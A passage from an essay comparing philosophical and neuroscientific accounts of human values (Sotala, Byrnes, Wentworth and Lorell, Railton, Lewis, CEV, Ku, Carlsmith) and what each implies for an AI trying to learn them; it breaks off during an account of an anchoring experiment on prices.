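His theory also suggests a standard that looks more purely scientific, on which a value error is a value function's overestimate or underestimate of the rewards to come. Suppose the man who avoids zoos assigns a visit a value of −5, but if he went he would see no snakes, enjoy the penguins and receive rewards worth +2. His valuation is off by seven, and one could establish this by taking him to the zoo.

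This standard counts too many things as errors. Sotala distinguishes instrumental values, which lose their appeal when they stop leading to the original reward, from intrinsic values, which survive the loss. A tailor who learned to care about neat stitching because customers praised it may still care after he retires and nobody sees his work. Unless the stitching has become rewarding in itself, his value function now predicts a reward that never arrives. The standard counts that as an error, but on Sotala's definition his care for neat stitching is an intrinsic value, and many people would admire him for it. The standard also can't count the rewards themselves as mistaken, so someone who enjoys humiliating others, and correctly expects to enjoy it, makes no error by this standard.

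Sotala describes how a value learner might use his definition. It would map a person's sources of reward, then the concepts that carry feeling for that person, and use these to work out how the person would rank possible outcomes. Where the person's values conflict, it would imitate how people reason about a dilemma, considering each side in turn until one feels right. He notes that the order of dilemmas could matter, because settling one might weaken the intuitions on the losing side and change how the next is settled. He also says the theory doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, and wouldn't have predicted the finding that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgements, which favour the greatest total benefit.

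### Emotions shared with other mammals

Sotala leaves open which rewards people start with. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) propose that a value learner should begin with the emotions that humans share with other mammals. They informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. They suggest that much of what looks complicated in human values comes from the last two, and that the starting point may be fairly simple.

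For that starting point they use a list by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven of seven emotional systems common to mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. The panic or grief system, for instance, makes a young animal distressed when it is separated from its mother and drives it back towards company. Panksepp and Biven place the foundations of these systems mostly in regions deep below the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which is highly developed in humans. A learner that started with the seven systems as a rough guess might need fewer examples to work out what a particular person cares about, and so do less damage while learning.

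Sarma and Hay also hope that a common base would make some conflicts easier to resolve. In their example, one friend wants Indian food because he likes spice, and the other wants Italian because he likes noodles, so both are happy with Thai. Their positions conflicted, but their underlying values were compatible. An AI that understood people's underlying values might find similar solutions to larger disputes.

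This gives Sarma and Hay a modest account of error, in which a person is mistaken when they insist on a position that doesn't serve the value behind it. But that is usually a mistake about facts, since the friend who demands Indian food hasn't thought of Thai. The account does not identify errors in the seven systems themselves, where some conflicts begin. Sarma and Hay note that rage can bring feelings of triumph when it leads to victory. If two rivals each want to defeat the other, looking beneath their positions will reveal the same value in both, but no outcome can satisfy them both.

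The proposal also depends on whether the seven systems exist as Panksepp describes them. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) acknowledge this in *AI Safety and Reproducibility* and call for a systematic effort to repeat the key experiments before anyone builds AI on their results. They note that researchers in several fields had often failed to reproduce published findings. Since nobody can repeat every study, they suggest starting with "linchpin" results, those that would most raise confidence in a whole body of work. Researchers would nominate candidates on an open, wiki-style platform and debate them until they agreed on priorities.

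The first candidates Sarma and colleagues suggest are the findings behind theories of emotion. Panksepp and others think that emotions come from programmes that evolution has conserved across species. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and others argue that people construct emotions mostly by interpreting their situation in light of what they have learned from others. According to Sarma and colleagues, Barrett thinks the older literature may rest on questionable interpretations and on methods of uncertain reliability.

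Replication alone may not settle this dispute. Two research teams could agree that stimulating a certain brain region makes a rat attack and still disagree about whether the rat feels rage, or whether human anger is the same thing. Sarma and Hay suggest having a machine infer goals from large collections of videos, then comparing the goals it finds in people with those it finds in other mammals. This would at least test whether similar goals explain their behaviour. But if Barrett is right about human emotions, the seven systems are a much weaker guide to what a particular person values, because culture shapes the emotions themselves and not only the values built on them.

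### What experience and culture add

It is hard to see how genes could make people value something as abstract as honesty by attaching a reward directly to the concept. Genes build the brain before it has learned anything, and a newborn has no concept of honesty. When the concept does form, it presumably forms in a somewhat different pattern of connections in each child.

Shard theory, an account of human values from alignment researchers, starts from this problem. It holds that values come from a general learning process plus a fairly small number of innate nudges, such as pleasure in eating when hungry. Each reward makes the thoughts that led to it more likely to recur in similar circumstances. Over time this produces "shards", each of which influences decisions in the situations that formed it. A man may have one shard that makes him generous at his mother's table and another that makes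 him ruthless in a salary negotiation, with no master list of values behind both. A shard can be in error only when judged by his other shards or by some outside standard.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, gives innate mechanisms a larger role. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his division of the brain into a learning subsystem, trained by experience, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem that supplies the goals and rewards for that training. Byrnes locates the reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he claims that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from the reward function.

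That claim requires some innate rewards to respond to other people. Byrnes published a sketch in 2024 of how they might do so and developed it in 2025. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* applies it to AI. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" works the same way when the friend is thinking about oneself, so it feels good to be liked and bad to be blamed. Both rewards change sign with enemies, so people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights.

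Byrnes thinks that Approval Reward eventually produces pride in one's own character, even when no one is watching. He describes two ways this can happen. A girl might take pride in knowing everything about Disney princesses because the older children she admires do, or she might love the films first and gradually come to see that love as part of who she is. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed. On this account, a child who admires honest people can learn honesty from the general reward for approval, without a separate reward for honesty. A child who admires successful swindlers can learn other values from the same reward.

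The reward for sympathy doesn't fix whom people sympathise with either. Byrnes suggests that innate cues such as faces, voices and ways of walking reliably trigger it for family members and not for bacteria, but people differ on the cases in between. Someone who has always treated bees as little machines may begin to care about them after reading a blog post or noticing that their friends have started to care. People may also stop empathising with a suffering person because it feels better not to. If so, Byrnes's account explains compassion and callousness equally well, and treats neither as a malfunction.

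Others who broadly share Byrnes's picture of the brain think he looks for values in the wrong part of it. On their view, most of what we call values are concepts that people absorb from language and culture. A girl hears people talk about justice for years before she has to make a judgement about it, and by then she already associates the word with "good" and not with "cruel". Reward attaches to the concept and spreads to related ones. This would explain why people often hold sets of political opinions that have no logical connection, since they have heard the opinions together. Innate drives matter most when a person is hungry or in danger. In a comfortable life, they leave much of what a person values to culture.

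The linguistic view explains how values can differ so much between societies whose members have nearly the same brainstems. But it probably overstates the role of words. People can easily value one meaning of an ambiguous word and not the other, and people with little inner speech do not seem to lack values. The view also underrates the drives that stay active when people are comfortable. A man who has eaten well still wants his friends to think highly of him, and on Byrnes's account that wish is as innate as hunger. He may learn from his culture that he can win admiration by giving to charity or by buying a large car, but that learning works through a reward he was born with.

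Byrnes's mechanism is close to the one in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, which argues that, from early in human history, approval and disapproval worked as reward and punishment and so started a process that passes norms on. A commenter on Byrnes's *Social drives 2* objects that Approval Reward might keep people enforcing a norm without explaining why they started. Sympathy for victims could explain why people first punished violence, but people also punish breaches of fashion, which hurt nobody. The reply proposes that a social pattern first arises for reasons unrelated to approval, and that approval then helps maintain it.

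Researchers disagree about how much of this machinery is innate. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, rejects the prevailing theory that humans genetically inherit mental mechanisms specialised for handling rules. She defends a cultural-evolutionary alternative, which starts from what people do when they comply with norms, enforce them and comment on one another's behaviour. Byrnes could accept much of this, since Approval Reward is not specifically a mechanism for rules. But if people also learn from their culture to care about approval, pride and conscience lack the innate foundation he gives them.

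The temple customs that Sotala takes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt illustrate how culture might shape values. In Orissa, India, foreigners and dogs may approach a temple's entrance, bathed worshippers may enter the courtyard, and only the priest may enter the inner sanctum. Haidt suggests that children who spend years following such rules come to find the ideas of sacredness and purity self-evident. A map of their rewards would include the scoldings and approving looks, but it would describe what they now hold sacred in a roundabout way. *Beyond reductionism* (Sheldon and Ryan, 2025) makes a related criticism, arguing that computational accounts of motivation cannot adequately explain what energises human behaviour without higher-order constructs. Byrnes can rightly reply that explaining values by rewards doesn't prevent anyone from also talking about purity or autonomy, but an AI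 that has to act on people's values would need the higher-level description as well.

### Reward as evidence about values

The theories so far treat reward as what creates values. In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, John Wentworth and David Lorell propose instead that reward is the evidence people use to learn what they value. Someone who says, "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I tried it and it was dull," is reporting a false belief about what they valued, and not just a change in their urges. Wentworth and Lorell conclude from such remarks that people have beliefs about their own values and revise them in light of evidence.

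They illustrate this with escamoles, a Mexican dish. A diner tries it, enjoys the taste and concludes that escamoles are good. Then someone tells him they are ant larvae. He pictures them squirming, feels disgusted and lowers his estimate of how good they are. Someone else tells him they are very healthy. This produces no feeling, but he already believes he values health, so he raises his estimate again. Finally, he recognizes that he has an automatic aversion to putting insects in his mouth, which would have produced the disgust whatever his values were. He therefore gives the disgust less weight and partly restores his earlier opinion.

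In probability theory, this last step is called "explaining away", and some invented numbers show how it works. Let B be the hypothesis that eating escamoles is bad by the diner's own values, and suppose he starts by giving it a probability of 0.2. He thinks he would feel disgust with probability 0.9 if B were true and 0.1 if it were false. When he feels disgust, the probability of B rises to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

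Now he remembers his automatic aversion to insects. Given that aversion, he would expect disgust with probability 0.99 if B were true and 0.9 if it were false. The probability of B becomes

(0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.22,

which is almost where he began. The disgust is as strong as before, but it now tells him very little about his values.

This is the most developed account of error among the brain-based theories. A person can be wrong about their values just as they can be wrong about the weather, and they can improve their beliefs about either by following the ordinary rules of evidence. The account also explains how people can feel strongly about something yet disown the feeling, which Sotala's definition handles less easily.

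But the calculation works only because the diner has already decided that his aversion to insects is not one of his values. On Dearnaley's definition it may well be one, since an inborn preference against eating insects looks like an adaptation. The diner's enjoyment of the taste presumably also depends on inborn responses, yet he does not explain that away. He could say that he endorses the enjoyment and not the disgust, but then his endorsement would determine which feelings count as values. He can use the rules of evidence to reach a conclusion only after he has sorted the causes of his feelings into values and interference, and the rules give him no way to sort them.

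Wentworth and Lorell take up part of this problem in a second post, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, by asking what the beliefs are about. Harry Potter does not exist, but there are facts about him, and anyone who wanted to summarise the books without using the idea of a single boy would have a hard time. They think values are real in the same sense. If R is the record of a person's rewards, v is a consistent set of valuations and L is the length of the shortest description, then the person has values to the extent that

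L(v) + L(R given v) < L(R).

Describing a person's valuations first, and then the rewards they leave unexplained, takes less space than listing every reward separately. Wentworth and Lorell point out that this is an empirical claim. If a person's rewards did not compress in this way, a sceptic would be right to say that the person had no real values.

The test also distinguishes a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. Wentworth and Lorell say that ageing and pregnancy alter the body's rewards over a long period, so one valuation fits the earlier rewards and another fits the later ones. The values have then changed. But a man who thinks he wants power may discover that he is too squeamish to mistreat people to get it. If he would have felt squeamish all along, his values are the same and he has learned something about them.

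Some cases are harder to classify. One commenter argues that the salt-deprived rats never changed their values, because they valued a stable internal balance throughout. The reply is that this is correct if a single valuation gives the shorter description of the rats' rewards, and that otherwise their values did change. So the answer depends on how much of the animal's life the description covers. For one meal, "dislikes salt" is the shortest description. Over a year in which the rat runs short of salt many times, the rule about internal balance is probably the shortest.

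Wentworth and Lorell also want to exclude rewards that come from a faulty source. If half a television screen turns blue, viewers conclude the set has broken, not that half the scenery has vanished. In the same way, they argue, a person who feels a drug rush should conclude that the drug is interfering with the reward signal, not that their values have changed.

Compression alone does not support this conclusion. If a person takes the same drug every evening for ten years, their record of rewards is very regular, and the shortest description of it would probably include the drug among the things they value. The drug's effect on the body is not enough either, because pregnancy also affects the body, and Wentworth and Lorell treat its effects as a real change in values. They need another reason to say that pregnancy creates a new value while the drug is a case of a broken screen.

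In a comment under the post, Byrnes suggests where that reason comes from. Some people who take a drug say that it hijacks their reward system, while others say that they like it and think it's wonderful. The drug may feel equally good to both groups, but he suggests that they differ in how they feel about the thought of themselves pursuing it. People who find that thought unpleasant, perhaps because of what their friends would think, describe the craving as an intrusion from outside, while people who find it pleasant describe the drug as something they want. On this account, people who call the rush a false signal are reporting how they feel about seeing themselves as someone who pursues the drug.

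In his other example, a woman takes an allergy pill that makes her more and more tired. At first she sees the tiredness as a side effect that interferes with her work. Later she gives up on the work and her New Year's resolutions and decides she just wants to sleep. The pill affected her throughout, but at some point she began to treat its effect as her own wish rather than as interference.

The post replies that this is mostly compatible with its theory. Pursuing a drug and seeing oneself pursue it can produce different rewards, so a person can assign each its own value. This is a fair answer, and it lets the theory describe both drug users accurately. But it means abandoning the comparison with the broken television, because if the unpleasant self-image is just one more reward in the record, it can outweigh the pleasant rush but cannot show that the rush is false.

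Another exchange under the post considers someone whose brain has lost all its reward signals and who receives a device for programming new ones. The commenter thinks this person would use their remaining values to decide what to program, so there must be more to values than the reward stream. The reply compares the brain to a messaging service that loses its database and restores it from stored copies. The database is still the normal source of the messages, even if the copies once had to replace it. This reply preserves the theory for ordinary life but concedes that a person could, for a while, have values that no current reward supports, much like the tailor and his stitching.

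### Different readings of one person

Another commenter worries about influences such as friends and parents, which are neither drugs nor faults. A child who happens to grow up among dutiful, hard-working friends may come to feel good about hard work, but the same child with other parents might have learned to love puzzles. It is hard to tell afterward whether the friends revealed, created or imposed the value.

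Suppose Marta had such a childhood. She is proud of being a hard worker. She checks her messages late at night and feels a strong pull to do so, but gets no pleasure from it. Last summer she took a month's holiday and was surprised by how little she missed her job.

For Sotala, the late-night checking is wanting without liking and probably isn't one of the values that matter. Hard work is one of them as long as the idea of it still feels good to her, even if the praise that made it feel good stopped years ago. Sarma and Hay would look for an older motive beneath it, perhaps care for her family or distress at the thought of losing their affection, and would ask whether sixty hours a week in an office serves that motive. Byrnes would trace her pride to Approval Reward. He could explain how hard work became part of her self-image, but that would not make valuing it a mistake. On the linguistic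 view, "hard work" is what she values, and searching for a deeper drive would replace her value with a different one.

Wentworth and Lorell would focus most on the holiday, which is evidence that she had overestimated how much she values her job, unless something else explains it, such as exhaustion. Dearnaley would ask whether the preference is an adaptation at all. An AI trying to help Marta could probably offer to silence her messages at night whichever of these theories it accepted. Before it encouraged her to work less, it would have to decide whether her pride in hard work was a value to respect or a habit that was no longer rewarded.

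## The idealising view that values are what people would want if better informed

On the idealising view, a person's values are what they would want under improved conditions, such as being better informed, and a valuation is mistaken if it would not survive those conditions. Marta's pride in hard work, for example, is mistaken if she would lose it once she knew exactly what sixty hours a week were doing to her health and friendships, and could clearly picture how she would live if she stopped. This definition includes a standard of error, whereas the brain-based theories needed a separate one.

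Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, calls this view "idealizing subjectivism". It is subjectivist because it holds that values depend on people's own attitudes, and idealising because the attitudes it counts are improved ones. He writes that the view has been something like his best guess, and that many people he knows take it for granted.

### Railton's informed adviser

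In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton uses this idea to define what is good for a person. He credits Richard Brandt's work on "rational desire" in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), though he fears that Brandt would find much of Railton's version wrong-headed.

Railton starts with what people actually want. He compares wanting something to finding sugar sweet, since both depend on how a person is built and on the thing in front of them. But wants often reflect ignorance or confusion, as people learn in hindsight, so he improves the person who has them. Take someone called A and supply complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. Call the result A+. Then, roughly,

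X is good for A if and only if A+, imagining being in A's place, would want A to seek X.

The question is what A+ would want for A, rather than for A+, because the two have different needs. For example, A+ already has all the information and so doesn't need more, but may well want A to get some.

Railton gives the example of Lonnie, who is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He wants to settle his stomach and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, a better-informed version of Lonnie, can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, which travellers often fail to notice, and that milk would make it worse. Clear fluids would soon help, and would even ease his homesickness. If Lonnie-Plus were about to take Lonnie's place, he would want to want clear fluids, so on Railton's view they are good for Lonnie, unlike the milk.

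On Railton's account, facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation make the fluids good for him. The adviser's opinion is a response to those facts and does not itself make the fluids good. Railton compares the adviser to a fully informed physicist who might give a one-in-five chance to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium. The physicist gives that figure because of the laws of physics, which do not depend on the physicist.

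Dehydration explains why Lonnie needs fluids whether or not anyone would want them for him. But if a woman loves chess for its own sake, it is harder to name a fact that makes chess good for her, other than that she would still want it if fully informed. Zhuang (2025) also focuses on intrinsic interests in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, and argues that the analysis has difficulty achieving all of its goals.

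Lonnie's mistake is mostly a false belief about the facts, like that of the woman who thought her sugary drink was healthy. Her brother is a better test of Railton's standard because he knew what the drink would do to him. He can still fall short of the standard, which requires knowledge to be vivid as well as complete. He may know the statistics without having imagined losing his sight to diabetes. The craving need not disappear once he imagines this, since Railton grants that a desire can outlast the discovery that one's informed self would reject it. Railton judges the desire by whether the brother's informed self would want him to go on wanting the drink. If so, the brother is making no mistake on Railton's view.

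Railton also accepts that some people might be "put together" so that they cannot flourish without things that others find repulsive. He would rather call such things morally bad than pretend that they could never be good for anyone. His definition covers only what is good for a particular person, and he gives a separate account of right and wrong.

### How wants come to fit interests

Railton also describes how ordinary people, who have no informed adviser, sometimes come to want what is good for them. When he continues Lonnie's story, Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Still craving something familiar, he sees a sign for 7-Up and drinks two bottles. His mood improves within hours, so he buys more, and he wakes the next morning feeling much better. After several such trips, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why they help.

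This process resembles the learning from reward that Sotala and Byrnes describe, but Railton adds a standard for judging the result. The learning has gone well when Lonnie's wants move closer to what Lonnie-Plus would want for him. Some people, though, never have the experiences that would correct their wants. Culture passes on the lessons of many lives, but people can also learn from it to want things that are bad for them.

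Railton predicts from this account, among other things, that people should usually judge their own interests better than others can, and that they should agree most about what is desirable where they are most alike, as in their basic motives. He claims only that these predictions match widely held views, not that he knows they are correct.

Railton also anticipates Dearnaley's point about mismatch. In a footnote, he observes that most human evolution took place in circumstances unlike the present, so evolved motives may now lead people away from what would please them most. In another, he asks why people eat so much refined sugar, even in societies that know it is harmful. He attributes this to how human bodies respond to sugar and how production and consumption grew together. He and Dearnaley could therefore agree on much of the explanation, but they differ over why overeating sugar is a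 mistake. For Railton, it is a mistake if an informed person would want themselves to stop, whatever the appetite evolved to do.

### Lewis on what people want to want

David Lewis emphasises imagination more than information. In *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989), he proposes that a thing of the right kind is a value exactly when "we" would tend to value it under ideal conditions. He calls this definition schematic because it leaves open what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

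According to *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan, 2021), to value something is to desire to desire it. A man who craves a cigarette and wishes he did not crave it desires the cigarette but does not value it. Byrnes noticed a similar difference between drug users who see their craving as an intrusion and those who embrace it. On this account, the ideal conditions are those of imaginative acquaintance, in which a person imagines the thing fully enough to know what it would be like. Who "we" are depends on how widely people share these dispositions. In the extreme case, someone who calls a thing valuable is speaking only for himself.

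On this account, people can go wrong in two ways. The first is to make a mistaken valuation. A student who admires the calm of monasteries may wish that he wanted to be a monk, but lose that wish once he properly imagines forty years of rising before dawn. The second is to have desires that do not match one's valuation, as the smoker does, even though his valuation may be sound. A learner that recorded only what people desire would fail to distinguish the smoker from someone who is glad to smoke.

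Lewis says his theory reduces facts about value to facts about psychology. He denies that it makes people infallible about values, but he admits that it comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been valuable if people had had different dispositions. Dearnaley's definition has a similar consequence, since a species with a different history would have inherited different values. Dearnaley accepts this more readily because he is not trying to say what is valuable for every possible creature.

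Lewis does not expect ideal conditions to produce a single ranking of values either. Nolan quotes Lewis's conviction that values are so diverse, and conflict so much, that even God could not pursue some without betraying others. An idealised person might therefore still have the same kind of gaps that Dearnaley finds in shared moral intuitions.

Nolan also cites two 1991 letters to the philosopher Philip Pettit in which Lewis distinguishes trying to have a quality oneself from trying to make it widespread. A woman who values courage in the first way wants to be brave. If an AI responded by training ten strangers to be brave while encouraging her to stay at home, it would increase the amount of courage in the world but misunderstand what she wanted. A definition of values that lists only good outcomes can miss this difference unless it specifies whose courage matters.

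### Coherent extrapolated volition

Railton's definition concerns one person at a time, while Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), designed as a goal for an AI, applies a similar test to everyone at once. He defined it in 2004 as what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. As Moore and Gottlieb quote it in *Alignment*, the definition is limited to cases "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges, where our wishes cohere rather than interfere". It also requires the AI to extrapolate and interpret people's wishes in the way they themselves wish.

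LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes CEV as a procedure in which an AI predicts what idealised people would want, repeats the prediction for humanity as a whole, and picks out the desires that converge. Yudkowsky's more technical account in *What I Think, If Not Why* uses the idea of a reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and particular judgements no longer conflict. A person might reach any of several such equilibria. The AI would overlay the possible equilibria of the whole species, find what has the most coherent support among them, and rewrite its own goals accordingly. The designers would not put their personal values into it directly.

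The war between Athens and Sparta shows how CEV's conditions differ in their effects. Suppose that the Athenian and the Spartan learn everything about the war and each still prefers victory to a fair peace. Neither preference is an error, because both survive full knowledge of the war, but they interfere with each other, so under CEV the AI acts on neither. If the two had grown up farther together, however, each might have come to care about the other's city. Both would then want a fair peace, and the AI could act on that wish.

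CEV therefore excludes wishes for two reasons. Some would disappear if the person knew more or thought longer, which makes them mistakes by CEV's standard. Others would remain but conflict with what other people want. Someone who would still want to live by strict religious rules after any amount of reflection has made no mistake, even if nobody else would want the same, but CEV gives the AI no mandate to make everyone live that way.

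Yudkowsky began to move away from the details almost immediately. The introduction to Yudkowsky (2004), *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, jokes that the text should not become badly out of date until late June, and an update adds that it took two days, though the text was still not far from the mark. A later reference entry that he edited with others, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the central idea and restates the conditions. The AI would do what most existing people would predictably want if they knew everything the AI knew, thought as fast as the AI and considered all the arguments, and knew themselves perfectly, with better self-control or more ability to change themselves.

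The same entry recommends CEV for an extremely advanced AI only if its builders are "extremely confident" that they can align it with complicated targets. CEV is therefore a poor choice for a first attempt, but it suits Dearnaley's scenario, since his AI systems already want to serve people.

### Ku's definition from a model of the brain

CEV leaves "what people would want" in ordinary language, but a programmer would need a more exact definition. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, June Ku tries to give one that a computer could in principle evaluate. She assumes unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world and of every adult brain in it, so no real computer could run it.

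The first task is to find the beliefs and values in a brain, given only its physical states and what causes what. Ku looks for a decision algorithm, a formal description of an agent with beliefs and preferences, that the brain can count as carrying out. Each brain state has to correspond to a state of the algorithm, and two routes have to lead to the same place. One can let the brain run and then translate the result into the language of beliefs and decisions, or translate first and then let the algorithm run. In simplified notation, let b be a brain state, T the brain's next step, f the translation and D the algorithm's next step. Then

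f(T(b)) = D(f(b)).

Many algorithms might pass this test, so Ku adds criteria in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. The algorithm should compress the brain's behaviour well, as the valuations do in Wentworth and Lorell's theory, and its beliefs should obey the laws of probability. Elsewhere she adds that the explanation should be simple and describe the person as instrumentally rational, meaning good at choosing means to their ends.

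The second task is to improve the values identified in the first. Ku defines a brain's rational utility function as the one its own decision algorithm would reach if it made more optimal decisions while avoiding unrelated distortions of value. According to her explanation, the code calculates this by combining the values of many possible continuations of the person, much as a parliament combines its members' votes.

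Ku's theory of error is in her definition of "distortion". A computer simulating someone thinking for longer has to place them in particular circumstances, which might change their values in irrelevant ways. She defines a distortion as a change in value that is not governed by satisfying the person's higher-order decision criteria, which are their own standards for deciding what to value or how to decide. If a man gives up hunting because of a simulated blow to the head, the change is a distortion, but not if he gives it up because he thinks through his principles about suffering.

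Ku's test addresses a question that Wentworth and Lorell left open, which was why a drug should count as interference when pregnancy counts as a real change in values. The test is whether the change responds to the person's own standards. But it may not give the answer they wanted. If pregnancy alters a woman's wants through hormones, independently of her standards, the change looks like a distortion too, unless it somehow fits those standards. The test also depends on people having fairly definite standards. Ku says her research is officially neutral about what these are, though she suspects they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium.

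Other researchers raised doubts about this in the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*. One worried about Ku's stronger assumptions and preferred a 2012 proposal by Paul Christiano because it takes fewer positions on the nature of ethics. Another concern is that people's basic norms may not fully determine their actual moral views. If a man's standards permit him to end up either for or against eating meat, nobody could derive his view from those standards, even with a perfect model of his brain. Ku's definition shows that an idealising view can be precise, but a precise definition may still not give a single answer.

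### Whether one mind could compare every life

All these definitions rely on a person or simulation that judges from a better position than real people do, and there is reason to doubt that such a position exists. To advise Marta, Marta-Plus would have to know what it would be like for her to be a surgeon, a nun or a mother of five, and then compare these lives. But what some lives are like depends on not knowing other lives. A woman who has spent her life in one village may love it partly because she has never imagined anywhere else. Someone who vividly remembers a hundred cities cannot experience the village the same way, so she may misjudge how good that life would be for a person who had never left.

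The information might also change the adviser. After absorbing every detail of every life she could lead, Marta-Plus might be bored, overwhelmed or indifferent to her old friends. Marta could then reasonably question whether to take Marta-Plus's advice.

Railton sees part of this problem. He says that giving people the information needed to find their interests may disturb what one wants to observe, just as asking people about their preferences can change what they say. He thinks this calls for a theory of such disturbances rather than general scepticism about interests. It also helps to ask what the adviser would want for A rather than for herself, because a bored adviser can still recognise that A would enjoy the village. But she must set her boredom aside to do so, and Railton admits that it may be psychologically impossible to set her own desires aside entirely.

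Railton suggests two ways to avoid relying on a single all-knowing mind. First, people can often say how a small change in belief would alter a desire. Lonnie, for example, would no longer want his wish for milk to prevail if he learned what milk would do to him. A long series of such changes might lead to A+, provided their order makes no difference, which Railton calls "a big 'if'". Second, psychologists might discover general laws connecting beliefs with desires. If full information fixes all of A's beliefs, such laws might fix A's desires as well, and nobody would need to imagine the adviser. He attaches "another big 'if'" to this suggestion.

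The first condition looks doubtful for the largest choices. Marta may read the lives of great scientists as warnings if she learns about the dangers of overwork first, but she may decide those dangers are worth accepting if she reads the lives first. She has the same information either way, but her values may differ. The same worry applied to the order of dilemmas in Sotala's value learner.

### When idealisations diverge

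Carlsmith lists circularity, indeterminacy and passivity among the problems that trouble him about the idealising view. An example shows how the first two arise. Marta might learn the same facts by spending a year reading alone or a year talking with friends. If these routes lead to different advisers, something has to determine which adviser's wants count as Marta's values.

| Procedure | Verdict on hard work | Procedure it recommends |
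|---|---|---|
| A year of reading alone | Keep it as a central value | Reading alone |
| A year of talking with friends | Care about it much less | Talking with friends |

Each adviser approves of the process that produced her. Marta could ask an idealised self to choose between them, but she would first have to decide how to idealise that self. CEV has the same problem because it is meant to extrapolate people as they wish to be extrapolated, and their wishes about the procedure may be unsettled or themselves need improving.

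A defender can say that more than one kind of life could be good for Marta. Railton allows that A+ might find several sets of wants equally appealing, and he sees no problem with that. But Marta's two advisers each tell her that the other is wrong, which is different from one adviser being content with either life. One could count as settled only what every reasonable procedure agrees on. If both advisers tell Marta to stop checking her messages at midnight, she would then certainly have reason to stop, but how work should fit into her life would remain open. This is a sensible policy for a cautious AI, although somebody still has to decide which procedures are reasonable.

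Carlsmith concludes that, without strong empirical assumptions, the idealising view cannot provide the privileged standard some people hope for. He keeps the more modest claims that people who already value something can be mistaken about how to get it, and that they can choose how much authority to give to various procedures and imagined selves. He adds that nobody can forever try to approximate the person they would become, because people also have to create themselves, often in the here and now. On this reading, Lonnie's craving for milk is still a mistake, but Marta's pride in hard work is a mistake only relative to an adviser whose authority she accepts.

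In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (2012), Andy Egan describes a further, recurring problem for theories like Lewis's. If a value is whatever produces a certain response in "us", it is unclear what to say when only some of us would respond that way. Lewis can let "we" mean a smaller group or a single speaker. This may be a good account of what people mean by "valuable", but an AI that acts for the whole world cannot use a different definition for each person when its action affects them all.

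CEV deals with this by acting only where people converge, so its usefulness depends on how much they would converge, which nobody has measured. Railton's prediction that people agree most where they are most alike gives some reason to expect agreement on basic matters. The later entry on CEV gives the example that nearly all extrapolated people might want to avoid becoming paperclips, which resembles Dearnaley's ranking of survival above extinction. Neither proposal gives much reason to expect agreement about how to live, beyond survival.

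The procedure itself could also produce agreement. If growing up farther together makes people conform, extrapolated humanity might converge on values that few people would have reached by their own reflection. Yudkowsky has reason to take this worry seriously, since he describes himself as strongly individualistic and says his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and tried to act on his behalf.

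### What science could settle

The idealising views already need a lot of science. Physiology explains why milk is bad for Lonnie. Psychology would have to predict what someone would want after learning more, and a complete neuroscience would have to supply Ku's models. Researchers can now test small parts of the idealisation by giving people accurate information or a trial of another way of life and seeing whether their wants change. Marta's month of holiday was one such test.

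Dearnaley keeps a version of CEV for evolved values that no longer suit people's lives. He and the idealisers could do the same research and agree on all the results. It might show that a man's hostility to the next valley is an adaptation, and that he would not feel it if he had grown up with the people there. It might also show that the retired tailor's love of neat stitching is not an adaptation, and that he would keep it however much he learned. Under Dearnaley's definition, the hostility is a human value, though he would let reflection overrule it, and the love of stitching is not. Under Railton's definition, the stitching is very likely good for the tailor, and the hostility is good for the man only if his informed self wanted him to keep it. No further fact about either man would show which definition an AI should use.

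## The sceptical view that there is no settled set of values to define

The evolutionary, brain-based and idealising views differ on what human values are, but all assume that people have values to define. Sceptics doubt this. Some psychologists have found that people seem to make up preferences when asked for them. Some philosophers think that people hold many values with no common scale, so there may be no answer to what a person wants overall. Other writers would stop trying to discover values and have people negotiate the standards that AI systems must meet. If any of these sceptics is right, Dearnaley's AI systems would have to change their research plan.

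### Prices from arbitrary digits

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students at MIT six products with an average retail price of about $70, without telling them the prices. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Any of these answers could commit a student to a purchase. When a sale depended on the stated maximum, the student bought only if a randomly drawn price fell below it, and paid the drawn price. This gave students a reason to state their true maximum. Someone who would pay at most $20 but wrote $30 might have had to buy at $25.

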